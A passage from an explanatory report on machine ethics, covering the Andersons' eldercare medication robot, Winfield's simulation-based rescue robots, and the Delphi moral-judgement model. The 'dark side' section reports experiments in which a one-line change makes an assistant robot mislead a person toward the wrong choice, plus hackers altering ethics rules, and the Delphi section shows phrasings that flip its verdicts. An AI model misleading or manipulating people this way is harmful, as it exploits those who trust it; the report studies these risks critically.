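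The learning method, inductive logic programming, looks for if-then rules that cover every positive example and no negative ones. Each training case gave the program one positive example, such as "accepting is preferable to trying again", and one negative example with the two actions swapped. The program started with the most general hypothesis, that every action is preferable to every other, and narrowed it as the examples came in.

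For each pair of actions, the program subtracts one action's scores from the other's. In both the virus and cancer cases, trying again is ahead by 2 on benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy. The cases differ only in harm, where trying again has no advantage in the virus case and is ahead by 2 in the cancer case. Since the correct answers also differ, the program learns that harm must decide between them.

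The program produced four rules, which Anderson and colleagues published as lower bounds on the differences. One action is preferable to another if at least one rule holds. This report adds the names for convenience, and "any" means a bound of −4, the lowest possible difference.

| Rule | Difference in harm | Difference in benefit | Difference in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy rule | any | any | 3 or more |
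| Low-stakes rule | −1 or more | −3 or more | −1 or more |
| Harm rule | 1 or more | any | −2 or more |
| Benefit rule | any | 3 or more | −2 or more |

A health-care worker "should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous" and accepting it would involve "either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence". So even moderate harm justifies trying again to persuade the patient, but a lost benefit justifies it only if the loss is large. This agrees with Ross's view that it is worse to harm people than to fail to help them.

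The Andersons said that fixed weights for the duties could not capture these judgements, and their own cases show this. If the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy are a, b and c, all positive, then accepting the religious patient's refusal is right only if 3c > 4a + 4b. Trying again with the cancer patient is right only if 2a + 2b > 2c, which means that 4a + 4b > 4c. These conditions cannot both hold, because together they would require 3c > 4c. A fully autonomous refusal therefore settles the matter however much harm will follow. A car that added up weighted outcomes, as in Google's patent, could not follow a principle like this one.

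### What the agreement with ethicists amounts to

The learned principle gave the correct answer in all 14 cases that the program had not seen, but only two of them needed a real generalisation. The other 12 follow from the training cases by a simple inference: if an action is right, it remains right when the duties favour it at least as strongly. For example, if the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, she should also accept one that will only make him uncomfortable. In the remaining two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would cause harm, but no further benefit is at stake.

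The answers counted as correct came from the project's own ethicist and from a book on medical decisions by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The Andersons took these views to reflect a general consensus, but 14 matches with the same few people's views cannot confirm that.

Anderson and Anderson tested a later program, GenEth, more broadly. Their paper *GenEth* describes it as a general analyser of ethical dilemmas that works out principles for different kinds of job through a dialogue with ethicists. They gave five ethicists, one of whom belonged to the project, 28 multiple-choice questions about what a machine should do. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. This is better evidence than the 14 matches, because most of the judges had no part in training the program. The test was still small, and because its questions described each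 situation in words, it did not test whether a robot could detect the same facts in someone's bedroom.

### From an adviser to a robot that acts

MedEthEx asks its user questions and turns the answers into scores, so a person supplies the facts and decides whether to take the advice. This is partly why the Andersons began with an adviser. Their eldercare system, EthEl, has to act on its own. It applies the MedEthEx principle to a similar dilemma, where the alternative to accepting a patient's refusal is notifying an overseer, typically a doctor, instead of trying again to change the patient's mind.

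The doctor enters five things for each medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could follow from not taking it (none, some or considerable)
- how many hours it would take for that harm to occur
- the greatest benefit to expect from taking it
- how many hours it would take to lose that benefit

From these, the robot calculates how the scores change over time. As the patient goes longer without the medicine, the scores for reminding her rise on both harm and benefit, and the scores for not reminding her fall. After she disregards a reminder, the scores for notifying and not notifying the overseer change in the same way. The robot acts once the principle favours acting over waiting. Nao can find the patient, walk to her with the medicine, talk to her and email the overseer.

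Suppose a patient is due to take a tablet at 8 a.m. The doctor has entered that missing it would lead to considerable harm (2) after ten hours, and that the tablet offers some benefit (1), which would be lost after five. The robot reminds the patient at 8 and she refuses. This example assumes that the scores change at a steady rate and that the robot treats her refusal as less than fully autonomous. Notifying then gains 0.2 an hour on harm (2 ÷ 10) and not notifying loses 0.2, so the difference between them grows by 0.4 an hour. The difference in benefit grows at the same rate, because 1 ÷ 5 is also 0.2. The difference in autonomy stays at −2, because notifying scores −1 and leaving her alone scores +1.

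| Time | Harm: notify minus wait | Benefit: notify minus wait | Autonomy: notify minus wait | Rule that applies | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 0 | 0 | −2 | Low-stakes, in favour of waiting | Wait |
| 9 a.m. | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2 | Low-stakes, in favour of waiting | Wait |
| 10 a.m. | 0.8 | 0.8 | −2 | Low-stakes, in favour of waiting | Wait |
| 11 a.m. | 1.2 | 1.2 | −2 | Harm, in favour of notifying | Email the doctor |

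A robot that checked continuously would send the email at about 10:30, when the difference in harm reaches 1. At exactly that moment the harm rule favours notifying and the low-stakes rule favours waiting, so each action counts as preferable to the other. This could not happen in MedEthEx, where the difference in harm was always an even number. The contradiction hardly matters in practice, but it shows a small risk in taking a principle derived from one set of cases and applying it to a machine whose decisions depend on the time.

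A more serious problem is that the ethicists' judgements don't determine when the robot should email the doctor. In the 18 cases, the difference in harm between trying again and accepting is 0, 2 or 4. When a refusal is not fully autonomous and little benefit is at stake, the ethicists would accept it if the difference is 0 and challenge it if the difference is 2. The program put its dividing line at 1, but any line above 0 and up to 2 would fit all 18 judgements. With a line just above 0, the robot would email the doctor almost as soon as the patient refused, and with a line at 2 it would wait until 1 p.m. Nobody had to ask a doctor or nurse, who could have suggested a sensible time.

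With the published rules and steady rates, the robot's whole policy for notifying the doctor is short:

- If the possible harm is considerable, notify after a quarter of the time it takes to occur.
- If the possible harm is moderate, notify after half that time.
- If considerable benefit is at stake, notify after three-quarters of the time it takes to lose it.
- If neither harm nor considerable benefit is at stake, accept the refusal and don't notify anyone.

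A pillbox with a timer could follow these instructions and send the same emails at the same times without any representation of duties. Unlike the pillbox, the robot can cite its principle when someone asks for an explanation, which the Andersons consider essential if people are to feel comfortable with such machines. The principle also applies to any medicine for which a doctor can fill in the five entries. But in a job this small, a machine with an explicit ethical principle behaves in ways that are hard to distinguish from those of a machine with good operational morality.

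### The condition that disappeared

In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson state that a care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would "fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty of promoting patient welfare". This version of the principle, adapted for the robot, omits the earlier condition that the patient's refusal must be less than fully autonomous. Instead, they assume that the patient is a competent adult.

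Without the condition, the principle gives the opposite answer in seven of the original 18 cases, including the religious patient who refuses the antibiotic. A doctor who followed MedEthEx would respect his decision, but the robot would keep reminding him and then report him.

The Andersons may have had little choice, because none of the robot's five inputs concerns the patient's reasons. Restoring the condition would require the robot to distinguish a settled conviction from a misunderstanding, which the 2010 robot could not do. If it had treated every refusal as fully autonomous, the autonomy rule would have stopped it from ever notifying anyone, even about a patient too confused to know what she was refusing.

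Reporting too much is probably the safer error here. An email doesn't force the patient to take her medicine, and it brings in a doctor who can ask why she refused. If she has good reasons, the doctor can change the prescription or the robot's settings. Still, a patient who has carefully considered her treatment and decided to stop may feel humiliated when a machine in her home reports her. MedEthEx has no score for that humiliation. Its autonomy scale rates a second conversation with her own doctor at −1, and a robot that uses the same scale treats a report to a third party as no worse.

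### A robot that ranks all its actions

*Robot Be Good* describes an imagined version of EthEl that works in an assisted-living home and does more than hand out tablets. It charges its battery in the morning, then goes round offering to fetch drinks and carry messages. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, the duty to prevent harm overrides everything else and the robot goes to find one. At ten o'clock it takes a resident his medicine. Later, when its battery is low and it has nothing else to do, it returns to the charger.

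The Andersons later built much of this with the roboticist Vincent Berenz. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the design in both a simulated and a physical robot. The robot repeatedly scores each available action on every duty, ranks the actions using a learned principle, and performs the top one. A 2017 version had six actions and seven duties. The table shows its scores at a moment when a reminder was due. It leaves out three duties (preventing harm, immobility and lack of interaction) on which every action scored zero.

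| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Charge | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The robot chose to remind the patient. Reminding, charging and looking for a task all had total scores of −1, so the choice depended on how the principle ranked the duties. This version also corrects one weakness of MedEthEx's scale, because notifying the overseer now reduces the patient's autonomy more than warning the patient does.

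The robot has a duty to itself to stay ready for work, which includes charging its battery. Isaac Asimov's laws for fictional robots put self-preservation last in a fixed order. Michael Anderson rejected any fixed order in an interview published as Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*. He said the robot should sometimes put its own needs first, when its other duties are not pressing, but not when its user might come to great harm in the meantime. That seems right, since a robot that never charged would soon be unable to help anyone. If two actions were too close to rank, he would let the robot pick either one when time ran out.

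The 2017 version based its scores on ten perceptions, such as whether the battery was low, whether the patient had refused her medicine and whether she had ignored a warning. If each is either true or false, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, many of them impossible. A team could print out the robot's choice for each one and have nurses check the list before the robot was used with patients. Nobody could do that for a robotaxi. The care robot also works in what Allen would call a closed environment, even though the house around it is an open one, because anything that happens in the house without changing one of the ten perceptions has no effect on what the robot does.

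### Allen's two complaints

In the online discussion of his 2011 essay, Allen described the Andersons' work as an interesting approach that might approximate people's subtler moral assessments. He was concerned, however, about the notion of expertise it relied on and its "rather thin representation" of the dilemmas.

The complaint about expertise has some force. It isn't obvious that philosophers who study ethics judge particular cases better than nurses or patients who have lived with an illness for years. Expert opinion also changes. Anderson and colleagues noted that respect for autonomy entered medical ethics through a recent shift away from paternalism. If someone had trained the same program on the judgments of an earlier generation of experts, it might well have learned to keep pressing the religious patient to take his antibiotic, and it would have done just as well on the test with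 new cases.

The Andersons gave several answers in other writings. Susan Anderson objected to modeling machines on ordinary human conduct. "We are not ideal beings!" she wrote, and machines could do better. In an earlier paper on their general program, *GENETH*, they called for a "revisable consensus of ethicists", which allows the principle to change when opinion does. They also argued that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let a machine decide on its own.

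That last restriction is sensible, and it removes most of the danger that a robot will impose one philosopher's opinion on everybody. But it works only if designers can tell in advance which decisions are disputed. In the GenEth test, the Andersons picked subjects on which they expected agreement, and 12 per cent of the ethicists' answers still differed from the program's. A robot that meets one of those cases cannot detect that ethicists would disagree about it. The procedure also leaves out the people most affected. A care home could easily ask its residents how soon they would want the robot to email a doctor. Since the ethicists' judgements leave the timing open, the home could follow the residents' wishes without overruling any expert.

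Allen's complaint about thin representation is harder to answer. MedEthEx reduces a refusal to three numbers, and two patients with the same numbers get the same response. Suppose one woman refuses a tablet because it makes her sick, and another because she thinks she has already taken it. Both refusals might score alike on harm, benefit and autonomy. Before doing anything else, a good nurse would ask the first woman about her nausea and check the second woman's pillbox, since a second tablet could cause an overdose if she has already taken one.

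The Andersons' method can be made less thin. If ethicists judge two cases with identical scores differently, the scores must be leaving something out, and the designers can add a duty or a finer scale. GenEth does part of this automatically. *EthEl*, a page by Franz, the company whose programming language the Andersons used, quotes Michael Anderson as saying that in GenEth "the representation is learned along with the principle". The program starts with few assumptions about how to describe a dilemma and extends the description as ethicists give it new cases.

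This is a good answer to the charge that three duties are too few, but it doesn't help a robot notice anything, because ethicists still tell GenEth which features each case has. The Andersons have said that they were concerned mainly with the ethical decision, not with how a machine would gather the information for it. That is reasonable for an adviser like MedEthEx, because the user can supply the facts. A robot alone with a patient has to gather the facts as well as make the decision, and a better principle cannot make up for facts the robot misses.

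### What the robot cannot detect

In the medication robot, designers and doctors chose nearly everything that could influence its decision.

| Fact about the situation | Where the robot gets it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which duties matter, and how they rank | The designers and ethicists | The list leaves out something, such as privacy |
| How much harm or benefit is at stake, and how soon | The doctor, beforehand | The patient's condition has changed since |
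| How long the dose is overdue | Its clock | She took the tablet before the robot arrived |
| Whether she refused | Its conversation with her | She accepts the tablet and hides it |
| Why she refused | Nothing | The robot treats conviction, confusion and nausea alike |

The doctor's entries matter most. In the worked example, either changing "considerable" harm to "some" or doubling the hours until the harm occurs would delay the email from 10:30 a.m. to 1 p.m. These entries describe a typical patient on an ordinary day. If a patient has a fever or has eaten nothing since the day before, missing or taking the dose may be much more dangerous than usual, but the robot would still calculate from the original entries.

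If a patient hides her tablet instead of swallowing it, the robot would miss this and record a success, since its calculation stops when she appears to comply. This might be worse than having no robot if a nurse who used to watch the patient swallow now relies on the robot's record. The opposite error, a false alarm about a patient who has already taken her dose, wastes a doctor's time. After too many emails like that, doctors would learn to ignore the robot, including when a patient is too confused to understand what she is refusing.

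Simple changes could close some of these gaps without adding to the robot's ethical reasoning. A pillbox that records when someone opens it would let the robot detect that the patient may have taken her dose early, and a button marked "talk to me first" would let her ask for a call before the robot reports her. The robot could also ask why she is refusing and include her answer word for word in the email. It wouldn't have to understand the answer, because the doctor could judge whether she was confused, frightened or sure of her decision.

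## Laboratory robots that step in to prevent harm

The care robot relies on a doctor's estimate of how much harm a missed tablet would do. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, built robots that estimate danger themselves by simulating the next few seconds. In his best-known experiments, a small wheeled robot predicts that another robot, standing in for a person, will drive into a hole, and moves into the other robot's path to turn it away.

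Winfield (2025) recalled in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that he had thought ethical robots impossible until he considered very simple acts of help. If you see someone about to walk into a hole in the pavement, you will probably stop them. To do so, you have to predict where they are heading as well as be a good person. Simulators can make such predictions, and roboticists already used them to test software before running it on a real robot. Winfield's idea was to let the robot use a simulator while it was moving.

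### How the consequence engine works

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called this mechanism a consequence engine. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. Twice a second, the engine goes through four steps:

1. It takes in the current position and heading of the robot and of anyone else nearby.
2. For each action the robot could take next, it simulates the following ten seconds for both parties.
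3. It scores how dangerous the predicted outcome is for the robot and, separately, for the other party, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. A rule compares the scores and passes the preferred action to the controller, which may then change course.

To illustrate the scores, Winfield and colleagues imagined a robot and a person both heading for a hole. The robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted outcome |
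|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe, but the person falls in |

The selection rule has two parts:

- If the person will be equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself.
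- If not, it chooses the action whose outcome is least dangerous for the person.

Only one action here gives the person a score below 10, so the robot moves ahead and to the right. An ordinary safety system would rule that action out because it risks a collision. Winfield and colleagues compared their rule with Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm.

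The rule puts the person's safety first instead of adding up the danger to both parties. In 2025 Winfield described the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. That is true in this example (8, against 10, 10 and 20) but not in general. If stopping the person would destroy the robot, the scores might be 10 for the robot and 4 for the person. A robot that added them would get 14 and stand still, but a robot following the published rule would step in. The robot would also have to sacrifice itself to lower the person's danger from 2 to 1, which seems excessive. If the person will fall in whatever the robot does, the actions count as "equally safe" for the person, and the robot sensibly saves itself.

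### The rescue trials

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, wheeled robots about the size of a hockey puck. They named the rescuer A, after Asimov, and used a second robot, H, to stand in for a person. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. H could not detect the hole, and the programmers gave A its location. A relied on an overhead camera system, rather than its own sensors, to track H. The cameras followed reflective markers on top of the robots, and a laptop ran the simulations and sent the results to A over WiFi.

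The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second cycle it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to try 30 actions for ten seconds each. Each action was a move to a different point on a grid around the hole and A's destination.

In the first trial, A was alone, and the direct route to its destination crossed the hole. A went round the hole every time. In the second trial, H drove straight at the hole. A started towards its destination as before, then left its route once the simulation showed that H would fall in. A came close enough to trigger H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away from the hole. A then went on to its destination.

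A rescued H in every run. *The Robot's Dilemma* (Deng, 2015), a feature in *Nature*, put the number of runs in the dozens. The runs were nearly identical, so the perfect record is good evidence that the mechanism works but weak evidence that it would cope with a different hole or a less predictable person.

For the third trial, the team added a second stand-in, H2, and sent both toward the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports the result of all 33 runs in *On internal models part 2*.

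| Robots rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

A therefore rescued 22 of the 66 robots in danger. Winfield thought A clearly had time to save one robot even in the runs where it saved neither. If so, a rescuer that picked one at random and stuck with it would have saved at least 33.

### Why the robot wavered

When Winfield studied the videos, he found that A sometimes "dithers". It would start towards one robot, detect almost immediately that the other was in danger too, and turn towards it. In one failed run, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds, so it spent about ten cycles of the engine without making progress. Winfield first wrote that A changed its mind, but told a reader of his blog that this was "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence".

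This happens because the engine starts afresh every half-second and keeps no record of which robot A set out to save. When both are in equal danger, a tiny change in position can reverse the choice. The same lack of memory had helped A in the second trial. The simulation assumed that H would travel in a straight line, and each fresh start corrected for H's slight deviations. A sometimes saved a robot in the third trial because of small chance variations in where and when the robots started. These sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other, which gave A time to get there.

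Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone whether a robot should save a child before an adult, as in Deng's example. But a rule that A must finish one rescue before it starts another favours nobody, and it is hard to think of an ethical theory on which it would be better to let both fall in. Another reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described the solution in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two equal harms chooses at random and then doesn't hesitate.

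### Humanoid robots that also take orders

Dieter Vanderelst, a colleague of Winfield's in Bristol, rebuilt the system for Nao, the humanoid robot the Andersons had used. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) calls the new version an Ethical Layer. It checks the actions the robot's controller proposes and can select or block them. The simulation theory of cognition, which comes from cognitive science, holds that people think by internally rehearsing actions and what they would perceive as a result.

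Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments in the arena, which now had two small tables, one designated as dangerous. A second Nao played the person and could give the rescuer spoken orders. The experimenters wanted the rescuer to follow all three of Asimov's laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival last.

| Situation | What the rescuer did | Priority it followed |
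|---|---|---|
| The rescuer is heading for the dangerous table; the "person" stands still and gives no order | Went to the safe table instead | Its own survival, when nothing else was at stake |
| The same, but the "person" orders it to the dangerous table | Went to the dangerous table | Obedience over survival |
| The "person" walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked the way, and went closer to the danger than the "person" did | Human safety over survival |
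| The same, but the "person" has ordered it to the safe table | Blocked the way first, then carried out the order | Human safety over obedience |

The layer scored safety with a smooth curve in place of the 0-to-10 scale:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The layer took account of obedience and the robot's own survival only if the value for the person's safety was above 0.75. Otherwise, it considered only the person's safety. Solving the equation for 0.75 gives a distance of about 36 centimetres from the danger. Vanderelst and Winfield said they had chosen the curve's two constants arbitrarily and that other values gave similar behaviour. An arbitrary choice is fine in a laboratory, but somebody would have to justify the distance used near a real hazard.

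The layer ran about once a second and considered at most five options, down from 30. It enforced a new action only if that action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best, which kept small measurement errors from making the robot switch back and forth. Vanderelst also programmed a humanoid version of the two-person dilemma. Winfield's *Could we make a moral machine* captions a video clip of it "our indecisive robot can save them both". Speed may be part of the explanation, because a much faster robot can waver and still arrive in time. In the 2017 experiments the rescuer could walk more than two and a half times as fast as the robot it was protecting, whereas the wheeled rescuer was only about 1.4 times as fast.

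Paul Bremner, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield published a further version in 2019. *Machine Ethics*, the introduction by Winfield, Michael and colleagues to a journal issue that included the work, describes this robot's ethical reasoning as both transparent and verifiable. Verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It can show that the robot will always choose the least dangerous action according to its simulation, but not that the simulation predicts danger correctly. These extensions show that the method works on other robots, but they are not independent replications, because all of them came from Winfield and his collaborators.

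### What the robot is sensitive to

The designers decided what counted as harm and whom it could happen to. The programmers gave A the hole's location and its danger score, and A could not respond if anything else in the arena changed. Anyone without reflective markers would not have appeared in the simulation. A detected that a tracked object was moving towards a marked area, much as a robot goalkeeper does when it moves to intercept a ball. Winfield's team had borrowed a robot football pitch for the experiment. The marked area mattered morally only because the designers said that it stood for a hole and that H stood for a person.

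Within those limits, A works out more for itself than the other machines in these cases. It predicts that H will fall in and calculates where to go to prevent that, repeating this every half-second as the positions change, rather than following a preset list of situations and responses. That is a modest form of functional morality. Winfield's engine estimates the danger to others as well as to the robot, a kind of check that the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco lacked. The robotaxi's software predicted the paths of a pedestrian and a nearby car but never checked whether they would collide with each other.

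The check's accuracy depends on the robot's model of the person, and the models in these experiments were very simple. The humanoid rescuer inferred where the "person" was going from the direction the "person's" head was facing. Someone who looked at the dangerous table while walking past it could set off a false alarm. A worker climbing into a hole to repair a pipe would also set one off, since neither robot could represent a good reason for being there.

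Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in *Machine Ethics* that perceiving risk and context accurately is difficult even in controlled surroundings. For example, the same fall endangers a frail person more than a fit one, and a care robot may not need to step in if a nurse is already there. They counted five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots by 2019, all in laboratories and far from practical use. One was a robot that sat in on conversations between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It could detect how loudly the patient was speaking, whether the patient had stood up to leave, and whether the adviser had asked the patient to take a medicine. It might then warn the adviser that the patient had once reacted badly to the drug. Loudness is again a proxy, this time for anger or distress, and a robot relying on it would miss a patient who goes quiet when upset.

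### Whether this is more than safety

Critics call such robots "safety plus" machines, meaning that the robots only extend ordinary safety engineering. Winfield and colleagues replied that someone who pulls a distracted child back from a hole acts morally as well as safely, because of the intention behind the act. They conceded that robots have no intentions but argued that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. By that reasoning, a lift door that reopens for an arm would also count as ethical, and so would the blunt plastic knives given to airline passengers, because the people behind them had good intentions too.

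The selection rule provides a better answer. Safety engineering mostly keeps a machine from causing harm itself. Robot A accepts some danger to itself to prevent harm that it would have had no part in causing, which we would call helping if a person did it.

Asked how ethical his robot is, Winfield answers "not very" in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). He calls it an "ethical zombie" because it cannot choose how to behave or justify its decisions afterwards. "The robot behaves ethically not because it chooses to but because it's programmed to," he says in World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016). The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper read the 2014 paper and told him he could fairly describe the robot as "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. She added that this was a much weaker claim than saying it can choose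 the right action all things considered.

Winfield nevertheless counts the robot as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification because it simulates consequences and applies a rule to them. This is doubtful, and Reilly-Cooper's description fits better. Moor expects an explicit agent to find reasonable resolutions when ethical considerations conflict, but in the only real conflict A faced, both robots ended up in the hole in 14 of 33 runs.

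### How easily protection turns into harm

In 2014 a BBC interviewer asked Winfield whether someone who can make an ethical robot can also make an unethical one. Winfield knew the answer was yes, but he didn't yet realise how easy it would be, as he later wrote in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016). Vanderelst then designed an experiment around the shell game, in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball.

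Two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One Nao played the person and walked towards a button without information about which was correct. The other, its assistant, had that information. It predicted where the "person" was going and the outcome of each of five possible actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes three versions of the assistant, which differed only in how a single line of code valued the predicted outcomes.

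| Version | If the "person" heads for the correct button | If the "person" heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Protective | Does nothing | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Goes to the correct button itself, and gets in the way | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The experimenters did not change the assistant's ability to predict. A robot that can detect when someone is about to be harmed, and work out what would prevent it, has most of what it needs to cause that harm. This is a good reason not to assume that ethical sensitivity makes a machine safe, because whoever controls the machine can exploit its sensitivity to a person's weaknesses.

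Real manipulation would be harder than this demonstration, because the experimenters programmed the "person" to follow the assistant's advice every time. A real player who lost twice would probably stop listening. But a confused patient who can't check what a care robot tells her might keep trusting it.

At first Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured ethical robots and concluded that engineering could not prevent misuse without laws to support it. By the 2018 conference version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They described three risks. A manufacturer might secretly build in behaviour that exploits customers, much as Volkswagen had cheated in diesel emissions tests. A user or technician might change a robot's ethical settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers might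 alter the rules of a whole fleet at once, which they considered the most serious of the three.

The paper discusses encrypting the rules and having each robot check them against a secure server. A failed check would shut the robot down in the 2016 version, but in the 2018 version the robot would keep running without its ethical rules. The later design seems better for a rescue robot that also has ordinary work to do, but an attacker could stop it from rescuing anyone just by making the check fail. Neither version would deter a hacker willing to steal the encryption keys.

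Vanderelst and Winfield argued that explicit ethical rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable" because a few rules control so much of its behavior. That is probably true of their own design. But a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid them, so removing its explicit ethical rules would leave an attacker with much the same information. It would only scatter the relevant code, making it harder both to corrupt and to inspect. In 2017 the two had recommended a separate layer partly because people could examine and verify it on its own. A compact set of rules is easier for both inspectors and attackers to find. Easier inspection may justify the added risk for one laboratory robot, but not for thousands of cars that share the same software.

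Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) explains why Winfield was no longer sure that ethical robots would do more good than harm, as he had expected in 2016. His doubts concerned only robots that apply ethical rules themselves. Winfield (2018) insisted on his blog that engineers must still design all robots to minimise ethical harm, which is a defence of what Wallach and Allen call operational morality.

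He was still less optimistic in July 2025, when he wrote in a retrospective that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years. He called machine ethics basic research by a very small community, and considered the conduct of the people who build and use robots a much more pressing concern. He also described the 2014 rescue as, to the best of his knowledge, the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot, although his 2017 paper with Vanderelst had also credited the Andersons' 2010 medication robot. His recent work fits these priorities. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026) introduces him as a developer of standards for ethics and transparency in robotics.

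Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, had reached a similar conclusion without appealing to the risk of hacking. She saw some benefit in continuing work on ethical robots, but thought it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. Winfield's scenario gives her some support, because a fence round the hole would have protected H as well as A did in the second trial, and would have saved both robots in the third. A rescuer like A would be most useful where the danger moves or nobody can fence it off, but in those situations its designers could not program in the danger's location in advance.

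## Language models as judges of what matters: Delphi and household robots

A language model can respond to almost any situation described in words, because it has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. Winfield's rescue robot could respond to only one kind of danger, in a place its programmers had marked. Allen's 2011 argument concerned machines with particular jobs, whose ethical sensitivity engineers would build up gradually. Ten years later, anyone with a web browser could describe an action to a program called Delphi and get a moral verdict on it. Engineers have since connected similar models to cameras and robot arms. These models can already discuss medicines, traffic and sick children, which might make it easier to get a household robot to notice what matters in its own job.

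### How Delphi learned its verdicts

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which has no connection to Colin Allen, released Delphi in October 2021. A user typed a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returned a verdict, such as "It's bad".

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi. They took a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. The judgements came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The design was bottom-up, with no written moral principles. The team traced the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that collecting many people's judgements of many cases could reveal patterns in their morality.

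On examples it had not seen, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model of the time. The team's later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples, and that GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without any. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The comparison also favoured Delphi, because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. A model that had never seen the collection could lose marks just for disagreeing with its crowdworkers, most of whom were educated white Americans.

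Delphi's handling of exceptions was more interesting than its score. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It classed mowing the lawn late at night as rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. These rules are defeasible, meaning they have exceptions, which nobody had listed for Delphi. To test how Delphi handled exceptions, the team wrote 259 situations with added context. Whenever the context shifted people's judgement, Delphi's shifted in the same direction, but the size of the shift also matched in only 74.5 per cent of cases.

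The ignition lock and the speed-limited car both lacked this ability, but Delphi also struggled with unlawful acts, according to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. Its makers thought that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but they found an emergency harder to judge. Delphi also had no way to check whether there was an emergency, so it treated any sentence containing the words "in an emergency" as describing a real one.

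### Potatoes, genocide and the missing review

Within days of the release, people were sharing verdicts that depended on a single word. Delphi labeled it wrong to mash potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but labeled genocide acceptable if the sentence also mentioned a good enough purpose. *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, written for Carnegie Council by Colin Allen and the philosopher Brett Karlan, gives other examples. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful.

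Allen and Karlan explained that Delphi's answer to a new situation was a statistical blend of people's opinions about situations described in similar words. Most sentences containing "violently" describe something bad, so the word is a fair proxy for harm, but it produced a false alarm in the potato example. In the genocide example, Delphi missed the harm, apparently because pleasant words about the purpose outweighed the word "genocide".

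A more systematic test also showed how much wording mattered. The team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, or about 105, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people or people from countries in conflict. When the team changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. Part of the original error may therefore come from misreading the first wording as a claim about how the world treats poor people, a mistake a person would rarely make.

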